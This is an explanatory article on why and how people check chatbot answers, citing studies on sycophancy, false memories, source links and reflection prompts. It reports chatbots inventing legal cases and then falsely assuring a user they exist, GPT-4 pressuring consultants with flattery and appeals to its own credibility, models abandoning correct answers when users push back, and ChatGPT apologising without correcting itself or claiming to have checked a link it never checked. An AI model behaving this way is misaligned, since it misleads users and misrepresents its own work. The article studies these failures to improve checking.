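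About a week later, participants saw the sentences again and said whether they had come up with each idea, and written each sentence, on their own or with the chatbot's help. The table shows how often they were right and their average confidence, from 0 to 100, about the source of the idea.

| Source of the idea | Source of the sentence | Right about the idea | Right about the sentence | Confidence about the idea |
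|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | 92.4% | 91.5% | 85.2 |
| Chatbot | Person | 37.7% | 79.0% | 80.0 |
| Person | Chatbot | 64.0% | 80.0% | 80.3 |
| Chatbot | Chatbot | 79.3% | 89.2% | 78.9 |

People were worst at remembering whose idea it was when they had put the chatbot's idea into their own words. They were right less than half the time, because they usually took the idea for their own, yet they were almost as confident as when they had done everything themselves. The participants saw only the sentence, which they had written, so it was natural to infer that they had thought of the idea too.

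A statistical model estimated that when people recognised a solution, they remembered where the idea came from only 39% of the time and otherwise guessed. Many said they had looked for clues in the writing, such as tone, grammar or British spelling, which fits the account by Johnson and colleagues.

The experiment used creative suggestions rather than facts, and it tested whether people misremembered the chatbot's suggestions as their own, not as coming from a reliable website. But people could make the same mistake with facts. A student who rewrites a chatbot's explanation in her notes may later think she always knew it, and people seldom check what they think they already know.

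### False memories after talking to a chatbot

A chatbot can also distort people's memory of an event they witnessed. Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, showed 200 people a silent, two-and-a-half-minute video of an armed robbery. Some then answered 25 questions, five of which were misleading. One was about a security camera where the robbers "dropped off the car", although the robbers had arrived on foot.

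One group answered questions on a form, another answered a chatbot with a fixed script, and a third talked to a chatbot built on a large language model. A control group skipped this stage. The researchers had instructed the language-model chatbot to agree with people's answers and reinforce them. When someone said yes to the question about the camera, it confirmed the answer, added details about the car and praised the person's attention.

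Everyone then answered follow-up questions about the video, immediately and again a week later. The table shows the average share of the five misleading points on which people had a false memory.

| | Immediately | One week later |
|---|---|---|
| No misleading questions | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Form | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| Chatbot that agreed with people | 36.4% | 36.8% |

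The scripted chatbot did not produce significantly more false memories than the form, so the chat format alone was not clearly harmful. The agreeable chatbot produced significantly more than either. Because it combined agreement, praise and invented detail, the experiment cannot show which mattered most.

The agreeable chatbot's influence lasted, but false memories nearly doubled within a week in the control group, which had not talked to it. The difference between the two groups therefore shrank from about 26 percentage points to 16.

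These results come from a 2024 system instructed to agree, so they do not show how often current chatbots distort people's memories in ordinary use. They do show why sycophancy can do lasting damage. If a chatbot confidently confirms a person's mistaken memory, she may lose the accurate memory that would have made her doubt the answer.

### Checks that people put off

A person who doubts what she is told may keep quiet out of politeness and plan to check later. The patient who doubted a high blood pressure reading did this, as does anyone who waits until she has left the clinic to look for her vaccination record. By then she may have forgotten her doubt, or may remember the advice but not why she questioned it.

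Psychologists have studied a similar phenomenon called the sleeper effect. *Nevertheless, partisanship persisted* explains that, over time, people can stop connecting a message with their reason for disbelieving it, and so start to believe it again. For example, they may believe a fake news story after forgetting that it carried a warning label.

Silently questioning whether a statement is true may temporarily reduce the effect of repetition on belief. In the studies that Ye and colleagues combined, repetition made statements seem truer by only 0.10 standard deviations when people had judged whether each one was true on first seeing it, compared with 0.47 when they had only read or heard them. This protection seems to wear off after about two days. When participants had received a sign that a statement was false, such as a correction, repeated statements seemed slightly less true than new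 ones (−0.18). Finding out whether a statement is true may therefore protect people better than only wondering about it.

False claims do not always become more believable over time. *The Trajectory of Truth* points out that the ease that comes from repetition should also fade, which would weaken the illusory truth effect. Ye and colleagues found no consistent change in the effect with longer delays.

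None of these experiments tested whether people who put off a check out of politeness later forget to make it. This sequence is an inference, though each step in it is plausible.

If it is right, waiting can lose the patient more than the embarrassment it spares her. Suppose she has only a 60% chance of remembering to check later, and wrong advice would cost her $200. With the other figures from the worked example unchanged, checking in front of the doctor is worth $11, which is the expected benefit of $16 minus $3 in effort and $2 in embarrassment. Checking at home would be worth $13 without the embarrassment, but the 60% chance that she remembers reduces this to $7.80. If wrong advice would cost only $50, she would do better to wait, because the expected benefit of checking in front of the doctor would be $4, less than the $5 in effort and embarrassment.

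A chatbot user has less reason than a patient to put off checking, since she can check in private at once. She may still delay because she is busy. But if she has saved the chat, she can reread exactly what the chatbot told her, while a patient usually has to rely on her memory of what the doctor said.

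## What happens when a user challenges the chatbot itself?

When a user challenges a chatbot, it may defend its answer, change it, or apologise and repeat it. None of these replies is good evidence of whether the answer was right, because chatbots sometimes defend wrong answers and abandon right ones.

### "Is Varghese a real case"

The best-known example comes from Mata v. Avianca, a New York lawsuit against an airline. In 2023 the lawyer Steven Schwartz needed court decisions to support an argument about a filing deadline. His firm's research service gave him little access to federal cases, so he turned to ChatGPT, which he thought was a "super search engine". According to the *Mata v Avianca sanctions order* (2023), ChatGPT responded to requests such as "show me more cases" by inventing cases, including a decision called Varghese with named judges and a docket number.

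Schwartz later asked ChatGPT, "Is Varghese a real case". It replied that the case "does indeed exist" and that he could find it on Westlaw and LexisNexis, two large legal databases. There was no such case, and the docket number and citation each belonged to a different case.

Schwartz gave the court two accounts of when he asked ChatGPT whether Varghese was a real case. The first implied that he asked before filing papers that relied on the case, and that the answer reassured him. In the second, he asked only after the judge had demanded an explanation, when he already strongly suspected that the case was fake, and the answer confirmed his suspicion. The judge thought the change of story damaged his credibility, and noted that he had already looked for Varghese elsewhere without finding it. It is therefore unclear whether ChatGPT's assurance ever fooled him.

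Either way, he could learn very little by asking, because ChatGPT produced its reply the same way it had produced the case, by continuing the text plausibly. Asking the chatbot is the easiest check, since it takes a few seconds and the user stays on the page, but it is weak because whatever caused the mistake can also cause a false reassurance. His failed search was much better evidence, since ChatGPT had no influence over what a legal database contained.

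A colleague might also have caught the mistake. Schwartz could not practise in that court, so another lawyer at the firm, Peter LoDuca, signed the papers. LoDuca had read none of the cases, and the judge found no evidence that he asked Schwartz any questions before swearing to a statement about the cases. He may have kept quiet out of trust, haste or courtesy. The judge ordered the two lawyers and their firm to pay $5,000, largely because they had stood by the cases after their opponent warned that nobody could find them.

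### When GPT-4 defended its answer

When management consultants challenged OpenAI's GPT-4 in one study, it did more than repeat itself. Walsh describes the study in *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*. Researchers from MIT, Harvard and the University of Warwick logged 4,339 prompts from 72 Boston Consulting Group employees, who used GPT-4 to decide which of a fictitious company's clothing brands deserved investment. The consultants often asked it to clarify or justify its suggestions, or pointed out inconsistencies.

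GPT-4 first responded with more statistics and analysis to support its original conclusion. If the consultant pressed on, it apologised, flattered the consultant and said it was making an effort, but kept the conclusion. When challenged further, it also appealed to its own credibility, to logic and to its rapport with the user. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* adds that the large amount of unrequested data could overwhelm users and lead them to override their own expert judgement.

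The escalation may partly reflect which consultants kept objecting. A consultant whose first objection changed GPT-4's recommendation had no reason to object again, so the later challenges would come mostly from conversations in which GPT-4 had already kept its answer once or twice.

Accounts also differ on the number of consultants. Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, gives 244. The 72 may be those who tried to validate GPT-4's answers, which is how Walsh describes them. If so, about 70% of the consultants never challenged GPT-4 in a way the researchers counted.

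Downes (2026), a commentator on education and technology, points out that the model dates from 2023 and doubts that the task had a correct answer. He says a business student might also defend a recommendation against a professor. Walsh and Stackpole report that GPT-4 argued for its conclusions even when they were wrong. But if more than one brand was a reasonable choice, "wrong" may only mean that an expert preferred a different one. The study is therefore good evidence of how GPT-4 argued, but weaker evidence of how often it defended a wrong answer.

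### When models give way

Other research finds the opposite problem, that models drop their answers too easily. *Not One Belief* (2026) reports that challenges which offered no alternative answer led models to abandon correct answers but not to fix wrong ones. Asking the question again did not lead them to fix wrong answers either. The paper also cites earlier studies in which asking "Are you sure?" lowered models' accuracy, and in which ChatGPT often failed to defend a correct answer against invalid arguments.

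Newer models seem to give way less often when users challenge them. In *Low-Cost Assays*, models released since mid-2025 gave way about half as often as the oldest ones. But *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026), which tested eleven recent models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, found that a single score can hide large differences.

The researchers gave each model a question, its own earlier answer and a one-line objection from a user, then asked it to answer again. They also ran each test without the objection and subtracted the result, because models sometimes change an answer when nobody has objected. They did this about 760,000 times in all.

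Most of the questions asked the model whether the narrator of a short moral story had acted wrongly. The table shows how many percentage points each of two kinds of objection added to the share of changed verdicts.

| Model | User is fairly confident that the opposite is true | User mildly questions the answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 38.1 | 4.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25.5 | 4.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.1 | 21.7 |
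| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.9 | 15.2 |

GPT-5 mini often adopted a user's opinion but hardly reacted to mild doubt, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 did the reverse. Across ten of the models, how easily an opinion moved a model didn't predict how easily a bare challenge would. So a user who has learned that one chatbot keeps its answer when asked "Are you sure?" can't assume that it will do the same when told "I think it's every ten years", or that another chatbot will keep its answer in either case.

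Models also changed their verdicts much more often when they were unsure. The researchers had asked each model every question 21 times beforehand. An opposing opinion changed a model's verdict about 40 percentage points more often when those answers had been divided than when all 21 had agreed. Claude Sonnet 5 changed its verdict on almost all of the questions that had divided it most. On questions answered the same way every time, the objection raised Sonnet's share of changed verdicts by 17.5 points, while Claude Opus 5 changed none of its verdicts.

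Sometimes the first answer was one that the model gave only occasionally. When challenged, most models then tended to return to their usual answer, almost regardless of the objection's content. The user may then think she has persuaded the chatbot, when asking the question again might have produced the same change.

The moral stories have no agreed answers, so these figures measure how much models changed their answers, not whether they became more accurate. Huang and Zhang also used arithmetic problems, where a change is either right or wrong. Under pressure, one model reworked the problem and corrected itself, while another dropped correct answers without showing any working.

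These results need not contradict the study of consultants. Many of the consultants asked GPT-4 to justify its recommendation, which invites more reasons, while Huang and Zhang asked for a fresh verdict in a fixed form. The length of GPT-4's analysis probably doesn't explain much of the difference. When Huang and Zhang placed a model's written reasons next to its first answer, an opposing opinion changed the verdict only about 3 percentage points less often than without them.

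### How much is the reply worth?

Suppose the woman with the tetanus question types "Are you sure?" The reply is useful only if the chatbot is more likely to change a wrong answer than a right one. If it changes right and wrong answers equally often, she learns nothing from whether it changes its answer.

The table starts from the 10% chance of error in the worked example. The figures in the first two columns are invented.

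| Chatbot changes a right answer | Chatbot changes a wrong answer | Chance the advice was wrong, if it changes | Chance the advice was wrong, if it stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 25% | 10% | 10% |
| 20% | 40% | 18% | 8% |
| 5% | 80% | 64% | 2% |
| 30% | 15% | 5% | 12% |

In the second row, the chatbot is twice as likely to change a wrong answer as a right one. By Bayes' rule, a change doubles the odds that the original answer was wrong from 1:9 to 2:9, a probability of about 18%. The original answer is still much more likely to be right than wrong, even though the chatbot has withdrawn it.

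If the other figures from the worked example stay the same, looking for her vaccination record is worth the $3 of effort whenever the chance of error is above 7.5%. In the first two rows, she should look for it whatever the chatbot replies, so asking makes no difference to what she should do. She can skip the search if the chatbot keeps its answer in the third row, or if it changes its answer in the last row.

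The last row is roughly what *Not One Belief* would lead us to expect on a yes-or-no question, though it seems perverse. If challenges turn right answers wrong more often than they correct wrong ones, a changed answer suggests that the first one was right. A user who pushes the chatbot until it agrees with her may then be getting it to abandon a correct answer.

A changed answer can still be informative, because models change their answers more when they are unsure, and unsure answers are presumably wrong more often. But the user can look for that uncertainty without pressuring the model, by asking the same question in a new chat, much as Kalai and colleagues did with the birthday.

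The details in a chatbot's reply can be more useful than whether it stands by its answer. If it responds to "Are you sure?" by explaining that a booster is due ten years after the last one, the woman can compare that with her own memory of an injection four years ago. She might get this information faster by asking "What would mean that I don't need one?" Even ChatGPT's false assurance about Varghese could be checked, because it named two databases in which the case should have appeared.

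Reasons alone don't make a chatbot's response to a challenge reliable. Huang and Zhang found that putting a worked calculation in front of a model could lead it to keep a wrong answer as well as a right one. A chatbot that can search the web is better placed to correct itself, because a search may find evidence that its first answer lacked. The user still has to see what the search found, since the chatbot's new summary may contain a new mistake.

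### How users confront a chatbot's mistakes

Few people write to a chatbot to question its answers. In *I thought having a robot would make my life easier mister*, Erdal (2025) searched a public collection of about a million ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. He found 24 in which a user noticed a factual error and pursued it over several messages, and analysed six closely.

Some users corrected ChatGPT as gently as they might have corrected a person. When it gave the wrong catalogue number for an asteroid, one asked, "isn't it 8758 not 11195?" Another followed ChatGPT's link to a laptop maker's website and found a message that the page did not exist. The user reported this and added, "I think that link is wrong". Because the error message left little doubt, Erdal reads "I think" as softening the complaint.

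This is some of the most direct evidence that people carry conversational manners over to chatbots, though it may only be a habit of phrasing. The manners did not last, and after two more broken links the same user wrote the complaint that gave Erdal's thesis its title.

Other users were blunt from the start. When ChatGPT misidentified a hymn, one wrote "thats not the right song" without saying what the right one was. ChatGPT apologised and confidently named another wrong hymn, then did the same again. It had abandoned two answers within about a minute because the user objected, but when the user finally typed the correct title in capitals, ChatGPT rejected it.

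A user was looking for a passage in an ancient Greek text, and ChatGPT quoted lines that did not appear on the web page it linked to. The user tested it by asking for the full text of the section, which was on that page. ChatGPT invented more lines, and the user left without replying. This is a better check than asking a chatbot whether it is sure, because the user compares its answer with something already known.

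Users also asked ChatGPT to explain its mistakes, and often suggested an explanation themselves. The user in the asteroid conversation asked, "did you hallucinate?" ChatGPT replied that it had not, and that the number was "an error in the information provided". The user disputed this in three more messages. Another user, after a series of dead links, asked whether ChatGPT had made up the websites. It answered, "You got me there!" This may not have been a real confession, because the user had earlier told it to make up answers when it didn't know them, and agreeing with an accusation is a plausible way to continue a conversation.

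### What the apologies do

When a person apologises for a mistake and says "You're right", the listener can usually assume that they now understand what was wrong. Users could not assume the same of ChatGPT when it apologised. One user, writing about Nancy B., a Canadian patient who won the right to have her life support withdrawn, told ChatGPT that Nancy B. had made the choice herself. ChatGPT thanked the user, wrote "You are correct", and then described her as in a coma and unable to make her own decisions.

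The user then pasted in 175 words that matched an authoritative account of the case, and ChatGPT paraphrased them. ChatGPT had earlier apologised and conceded the point without changing its answer, much as GPT-4 apologised to the consultants and kept its recommendation. A user who reads only the first line of such a reply may think her check has succeeded.

The explanations were no more reliable. ChatGPT told the user with the laptop that the link "may have changed since I last checked", although it had never checked the link. Erdal calls such replies "performative accountability". They sound like someone taking responsibility for a mistake, but a language model has no memory of why it produced an earlier answer. Blaming a changed website can also make the chatbot look more competent than it is, because it presents an invented link as an out-of-date one.

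Apologies can prolong an exchange that the user would do better to leave. The user in the asteroid exchange had the right number after one message, yet sent four more asking how the mistake had happened. When the Nancy B. user later found another error, they told ChatGPT to rewrite the paragraph without mentioning the family. The new version removed the error and came without an apology.

Erdal found his examples partly by searching for conversations with repeated apologies, so they do not show how common such conversations are. The users in them had also all noticed a mistake and decided to mention it. It is harder for the woman with the tetanus question to object, because she has only a vague memory to set against a confident answer. The conversations were with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and Erdal expects broken links to be rarer in current chatbots, which can usually access the web.

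### Does the next challenge feel harder?

A user who has objected once has to decide whether to object again. Between people, a second challenge is usually more awkward than the first, because it means rejecting the other person's explanation as well as the original claim. An apology or a compliment might make it even more awkward, since it can seem ungracious to keep criticizing someone who has just been kind.

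The evidence on chatbots mostly concerns trust. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments with 1,604 people. Participants either read a chatbot's advice about someone else's conflict or discussed one of their own with a chatbot. Participants whose chatbot took the user's side rated its responses about 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again than participants whose chatbot did not.

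People who trust a chatbot more may well challenge it less, but not because challenging it feels ruder. Cheng and colleagues measured people's opinions of the chatbot, not how uncomfortable they would feel contradicting it.

Heavy flattery may even put people on their guard. For *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026) asked 877 people to rate chatbots in conversations with other users. People thought better of a chatbot that seemed enthusiastic, but worse of one that seemed too eager to please. Agreeing with everything the user said had mixed associations with their ratings. But the raters were reading flattery meant for someone else, which may be easier to see through.

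The chatbot's resistance more obviously raises the effort of challenging it, which is e in the rule for when to check. A consultant who questions one figure and receives a page of new ones has more to check. Steven Randazzo, one of the researchers, told Walsh that people may accept an answer because they are persuaded or "just simply beaten down enough". Researchers cannot tell from a chat log whether someone gave up from exhaustion or embarrassment.

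In Erdal's conversations, repeated failures tended to make users less polite, not more hesitant. The user with the laptop went from "I think that link is wrong" to "It is wrong again" within two messages. But Erdal looked only for people who kept objecting, so his sample would have missed anyone who felt too awkward to object a second time.

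## Which changes to an AI system make checking easier?

Changes that point people to something specific seem to work better than general warnings. In experiments, people accepted fewer wrong answers when a chatbot's reply came with accurate sources, or when they had to examine their own reasoning before deciding. ChatGPT's standard notice that it can make mistakes had no clear effect. Most of these experiments counted how often people accepted an answer, which measures checking only indirectly.

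Designers can make a check take less effort (e in the rule for when to check), make it less socially awkward (s), or prompt people who would never have thought of checking. Source links mainly reduce effort. Checking outside the conversation removes any awkwardness about doubting the chatbot directly. A well-placed question can make someone consider that the answer might be wrong.

Jaidka and Cai distinguish between features that let users evaluate an answer if they choose to, such as source links and uncertainty cues, and features that build evaluation into the conversation, such as cooling-off periods. They also sort users by their ability and motivation to check. A user who doesn't want to check gets little from a link, and reminding users to check does little if they can't judge what they find.

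### Links to sources

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested source links with 308 American adults. Each person answered eight hard yes-or-no questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. An invented chatbot called Theta also answered each question and was right half the time. Some of its answers came with an explanation, some with three clickable sources, some with both and some with neither.

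The table shows how often people gave the same answer as Theta.

| What came with the answer | Theta was right | Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

When answers came without explanations or sources, people agreed with wrong ones more than with right ones, because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. Adding explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers. Adding sources increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones, so sources caused no needless distrust overall.

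Chatbots usually explain their answers, so the most practical comparison is between explanations with and without sources. Adding sources lowered agreement with wrong answers by about 6 percentage points, a useful but modest reduction.

Leaving out the explanation would help people when the chatbot is wrong but hurt them when it is right. If people behaved the same way with a chatbot that was right 90% of the time, they would answer about 74% of questions correctly with both an explanation and sources, and 69% with sources alone. They would do better with sources alone only if the chatbot was right less than about 57% of the time.

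Most participants, 189 of the 308, never opened a source, while 45 opened one every time they could. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had sources but didn't open them. The difference may arise because people who click are more careful. Even after opening a source, people still got nearly two thirds of these answers wrong, although the sources tended to be accurate. When a link leads to a long page, the reader has to find the relevant sentence. A link beside each claim that opens at the supporting passage should make checking easier and help readers catch more errors, but this experiment didn't test that design because it attached the sources to the answer as a whole.

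Kim and colleagues suggest highlighting the sources or putting them above the explanation. They also warn that fake or irrelevant sources could make a wrong answer look more trustworthy to anyone who doesn't open them.

### A second opinion at one click

A chatbot's interface could also have a button that sends an answer to a separate system, which would search for evidence and report whether any of it contradicts the answer. Pressing the button takes less effort than reading sources, and the user doesn't have to work out what to search for.

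Suppose 10 out of every 100 answers from a chatbot are wrong. The second system flags 8 of those, but also flags 9 of the 90 right answers. A flagged answer then has a 47% chance of being wrong, while an unflagged one has only about a 2% chance.

In the tetanus example, the woman could look for her vaccination record only after a flag. She would look 17 times in 100, which would take effort worth 51 cents on average, and the expected benefit would be $3.20. She would be $2.69 better off, compared with $1 if she always looked. The calculation ignores the effort of pressing the button.

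However, more than half of the flags in this example are on correct answers, so labeling flagged answers "wrong" would cause a lot of needless distrust. A label such as "Two sources give a different interval", with links to both, would let the user check which interval is right.

Having a second system check the answers, like asking a second chatbot, helps only if the second system makes different mistakes. If it flags only 2 of the 10 wrong answers, an unflagged answer still has a 9% chance of being wrong, but a green tick may convince the user that somebody has checked it. Using a model from another developer or searching the web should help. Hiding the user's opinion from the second system should also help, since models often change their answers to match what a user seems to believe.

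In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, people who consulted other AI sources were more accurate than those who didn't. This is only indirect support, because they chose their own second source and may have differed from the other participants in other ways.

### "ChatGPT can make mistakes"

A general notice is the easiest way to remind people to check. Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025) tested the notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." in *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*. In their first experiment, most of the 603 participants read a one-sided ChatGPT-generated article in favour of trickle-down economics, the idea that tax cuts for companies and high earners benefit everyone. One group saw the notice after the article. Participants then rated how much they agreed with statements about the topic and how much they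 trusted AI-generated information.

The notice had no significant effect on either. With only about 100 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a small effect. The trust data were only about 1.6 times as likely if the notice had no effect as if it had one. Spearing and colleagues also measured people's opinions, not whether they looked anything up afterwards.

Another group first read a 174-word passage explaining why AI-generated information can be biased or false. They trusted such information less in general, but the article influenced them about as much as it did people who had not read the passage. In a second experiment, the article influenced people less if they received a correction of its content, and not at all if they received both the correction and the passage.

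People can evidently accept that chatbots make mistakes without suspecting the answer in front of them. A notice that appears with every answer also doesn't show which answers are doubtful. The word "Verify" beside every instruction in Skitka's simulator was no more effective.

### Questions that make people think

*College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance* (Ren, 2026) tested a more demanding reminder with 342 students at a Chinese university. The students solved 24 problems that involved reasoning, interpreting data and judging whether claims were credible. One third worked alone. The others gave a first answer, consulted ChatGPT running GPT-5.4, and gave a final answer.

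Half of the ChatGPT users also had to answer three questions before deciding: what their own reason for the answer was, which part of ChatGPT's explanation rested on evidence rather than fluent wording, and what would make them reject its recommendation. These students accepted wrong advice 39.7% of the time, compared with 62.4% for students who used ChatGPT without the questions. They spent about 18 seconds longer on each problem.

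The instructions ruled out web searches and other AI tools, so the questions worked mainly by making students compare ChatGPT's reasoning with their own. This is only a partial check and would not have told a student whether a birthday was right, but it could help the woman with the tetanus question. If she had to say what would make her reject the advice, she might well answer "if I've had one recently" and then check whether she had.

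With the questions, the students' final answers were only 2.7 percentage points more accurate (75.1% compared with 72.4%). One might expect a larger gain. ChatGPT's advice was wrong on about a third of the problems, so the questions should have kept students from following wrong advice on about 8% of all problems. Some students presumably chose another wrong option instead, or rejected good advice.

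Ren reports that both groups usually followed ChatGPT when it was right, which would make needless distrust a minor problem. But the published averages are inconsistent. Students without the questions reportedly agreed with ChatGPT on 59% of the problems. Given how often they followed wrong advice, that would mean they answered at most about 51% correctly, well below the reported 72.4%. The drop in how often students followed wrong advice, from 62.4% to 39.7% with the questions, is encouraging, but another team should repeat the experiment before anyone relies on the size of the drop.

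### Making contradictions visible

People may also think of checking when an answer contradicts itself, as three of Theta's twelve wrong explanations did. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but it listed populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which make Brazil's share about half.

People agreed with 69.7% of the contradictory wrong answers and 83.3% of the consistent ones. Kim and colleagues did not add the contradictions deliberately, so the questions may have differed in other ways. They suggest software that finds and highlights contradictions.

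Highlighting would give readers a specific reason to doubt an answer. It might also make them reject right answers that contain a harmless contradiction. This experiment could not test that because none of Theta's right answers contradicted itself.

### When doubt does more harm than good

A reminder that makes people doubt everything can leave them worse off. The change in the share of questions they get right is roughly

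(1 − r) × w − r × c

where r is the share of the chatbot's answers that are right, w is the fall in people's acceptance of wrong answers, and c is the fall in their acceptance of right ones. This assumes that someone who rejects a wrong answer then finds the right one.

In Ren's experiment, acceptance of wrong answers fell by 22.7 percentage points (w). A reminder that strong would help overall if it lowered acceptance of right answers by less than about 11 points with a chatbot that is right two thirds of the time, or by less than about 2.5 points with one that is right 90% of the time. As chatbots become more accurate, a reminder therefore has to pick out their mistakes more precisely.

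The formula counts every rejected right answer as a loss, but someone who doubts a right answer, looks it up and finds it was right has lost only the effort of looking. Designers can therefore limit the harm by giving people an easy way to resolve each doubt they raise.

### Rewriting an answer

Developers can also train a chatbot to write answers that are easier to check. Suppose the woman asks whether she needs a tetanus booster and receives this reply:

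> Yes, you should get a tetanus booster, because protection fades over time. Would you like help finding a clinic?

A more checkable version might read:

> You probably need a routine booster if your last one was more than ten years ago. I am least sure of the date, because you haven't told me it, but your vaccination record should show it. Ten years is the usual interval in the United States (link to the official schedule), but other countries have different rules. If you have a deep or dirty wound, it's important to ask a clinician now, because you may need a booster sooner.

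The second version states what the answer depends on. She remembers an injection four years ago, and she can now type "four years ago" as information the chatbot needs, without contradicting it. If she feels awkward about pushing back, this removes most of the reason. It also saves effort by showing her where to look, and it may remind someone who had forgotten an earlier injection.

A specific invitation is especially useful in a long answer. Suppose an answer contains five facts, each takes $3 of effort to check, and there is a 10% chance that one is wrong. With the other figures from the tetanus example, checking all five would cost $15 for an expected benefit of $4. If the chatbot can point to the fact that carries 80% of the risk, checking only that fact costs $3 for an expected benefit of $3.20.

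If the chatbot picks a fact at random, the same $3 buys a benefit of only 80 cents, and the user may wrongly assume that the other four facts are safe. The invitation is therefore useful only if the system can identify its likely errors. One method is to generate the answer several times and flag the details that vary, though this misses any mistake the model makes every time.

### Stating uncertainty without hedging everything

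An AI system can express uncertainty by inviting people to check its answer, saying how sure it is, or highlighting doubtful words. Kim and colleagues cite several studies of these methods, which found that only some kinds of uncertainty information helped people rely on AI appropriately.

The wording a chatbot uses to express uncertainty has to vary with how reliable each answer is. If it adds "I could be wrong" to every answer, the phrase is no more informative than the notice at the bottom of the screen. If it hedges on answers that are nearly always right, people may reject them or waste time checking them. A developer can test this by collecting the claims that a chatbot described as, say, 70% certain and checking whether about 70% of them were true.

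Checking is also easier when a statement of uncertainty specifies what is uncertain. If the chatbot's answer includes only "I'm not certain about this", the woman has to guess whether the uncertainty concerns the ten-year interval, her medical history or the need for boosters in general.

### A neutral manner, and thanks for corrections

The rewritten answer also leaves out the praise. The evidence for this change is mixed. In the experiments by Yazan and colleagues and by Mizrak and colleagues, a warm or understanding manner seemed to make people accept more advice, both good and bad. A plainer style might therefore make people accept fewer right answers as well as fewer wrong ones. A plain answer can still be polite, and formal politeness seemed to help in Pak and colleagues' experiment.

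Users lose little if a chatbot stops praising their questions, because the praise doesn't help them judge whether the answer is right. A frightened patient may need some kindness, but the chatbot can be kind about her situation without implying that its advice is reliable.

The reply to a correction matters too, because it shows the user what happens when she objects. If she says she had an injection four years ago, a good reply would be "Thanks, that changes the answer. If the date is right, you aren't due for a routine booster for about six years." This thanks her once, explains what has changed, and makes clear that the answer depends on a date she might want to confirm. "You're absolutely right, what a great catch!" would flatter her and accept a date that neither of them has checked.

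Sometimes the user is wrong. If she says a booster lasts fifty years, the chatbot could link to the official schedule and reply, "Thanks for raising it. I still think the interval is about ten years, because the official schedule gives that figure." A challenged chatbot may defend a mistake or abandon a correct answer. The link protects the user against both, since she can settle the disagreement without judging who sounds more confident.

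If a chatbot thanks users for objecting to an answer, they should find it less awkward to object again, much as a nurse's thanks would encourage a patient to speak up again. This is an inference from how people treat each other. But users could mistake the thanks for proof that the chatbot had corrected itself, so the new answer should state exactly what changed.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

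OpenAI revised its Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave, in October 2026 and announced the changes in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), two of the spec's five core values bear on checking: honesty and transparency, which includes being truthful about what the model is uncertain of, and human agency, which means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

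According to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, the document also states that the model should not flatter people by telling them what it thinks they want to hear. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists rules from an earlier version, including "Don't be sycophantic" and "Express uncertainty". The uncertainty rule was only a guideline, which in the Model Spec means a weak default.

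*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage that resembles a prompt for reflection. When appropriate, the model can raise considerations a user has overlooked, such as whether she might regret sending an angry email, and help her think them through. It should not decide the conclusion for her. The example concerns a choice, but the same approach would suit a doubtful fact.

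Anthropic's equivalent is *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which it uses to train Claude. The section on honesty says Claude should acknowledge uncertainty or lack of knowledge when relevant, and express neither more nor less confidence than it has. It also says Claude should encourage independent thinking over reliance on Claude, and respect users' right to reach their own conclusions.

Under the constitution, Claude should not tell even the white lies that many people think are fine, such as saying you love a gift you dislike. It also should not give deliberately vague answers to placate someone. So Claude should not withdraw a right answer just because a user is annoyed, though it should still be tactful. In Axios' *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026), Amanda Askell of Anthropic says that telling people something hard to hear can be a way of caring for them, as long as it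 isn't harsh.

The rewritten answer about the booster would fit both documents. But they describe the companies' aims, and OpenAI says its models do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec. In Huang and Zhang's tests, some recent models from both companies often changed their verdicts when a user disagreed.

### Lessons from clinics

Four changes seem to make it less awkward for people to doubt each other: an invitation to ask, a routine that applies to everyone, privacy, and a third party who raises the doubt. The table gives a chatbot version of each, with the closest evidence from AI systems.

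| Among people | With a chatbot | Closest evidence with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Staff invite the question | The chatbot names the part most worth checking | Some kinds of stated uncertainty help, according to Kim and colleagues |
| Everyone checks | Sources appear beside every claim | Sources reduced agreement with wrong answers in Kim and colleagues' experiment |
| The listener checks in private | The user selects a sentence and checks it in a separate window | Yazan and colleagues' participants looked elsewhere more often than they wrote to the chatbot |
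| A third party raises the doubt | A separate system flags the claim | People who tended to consult other AI sources were somewhat more accurate in the same experiment |

Neither Kim and colleagues nor Yazan and colleagues measured how awkward people felt, so their results suggest that some of these changes may be useful with AI, but not that they work by sparing people embarrassment. Even among people, an invitation to speak up does not guarantee that someone will. Patients in the hand hygiene studies were much more likely to say they would speak up than to do it.

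Being able to check a claim privately probably helps less with a chatbot than with a doctor, because a chatbot user can already open another tab. A separate window for checking would mostly save her the effort of copying the claim and phrasing a search. It might also reassure someone whose chatbot remembers past conversations, if the company promised that her checks would not affect how the chatbot treats her later. But a completely private check does not help the next user. A button for reporting the mistake to the developer, without sending anything to the chat, would solve that problem.

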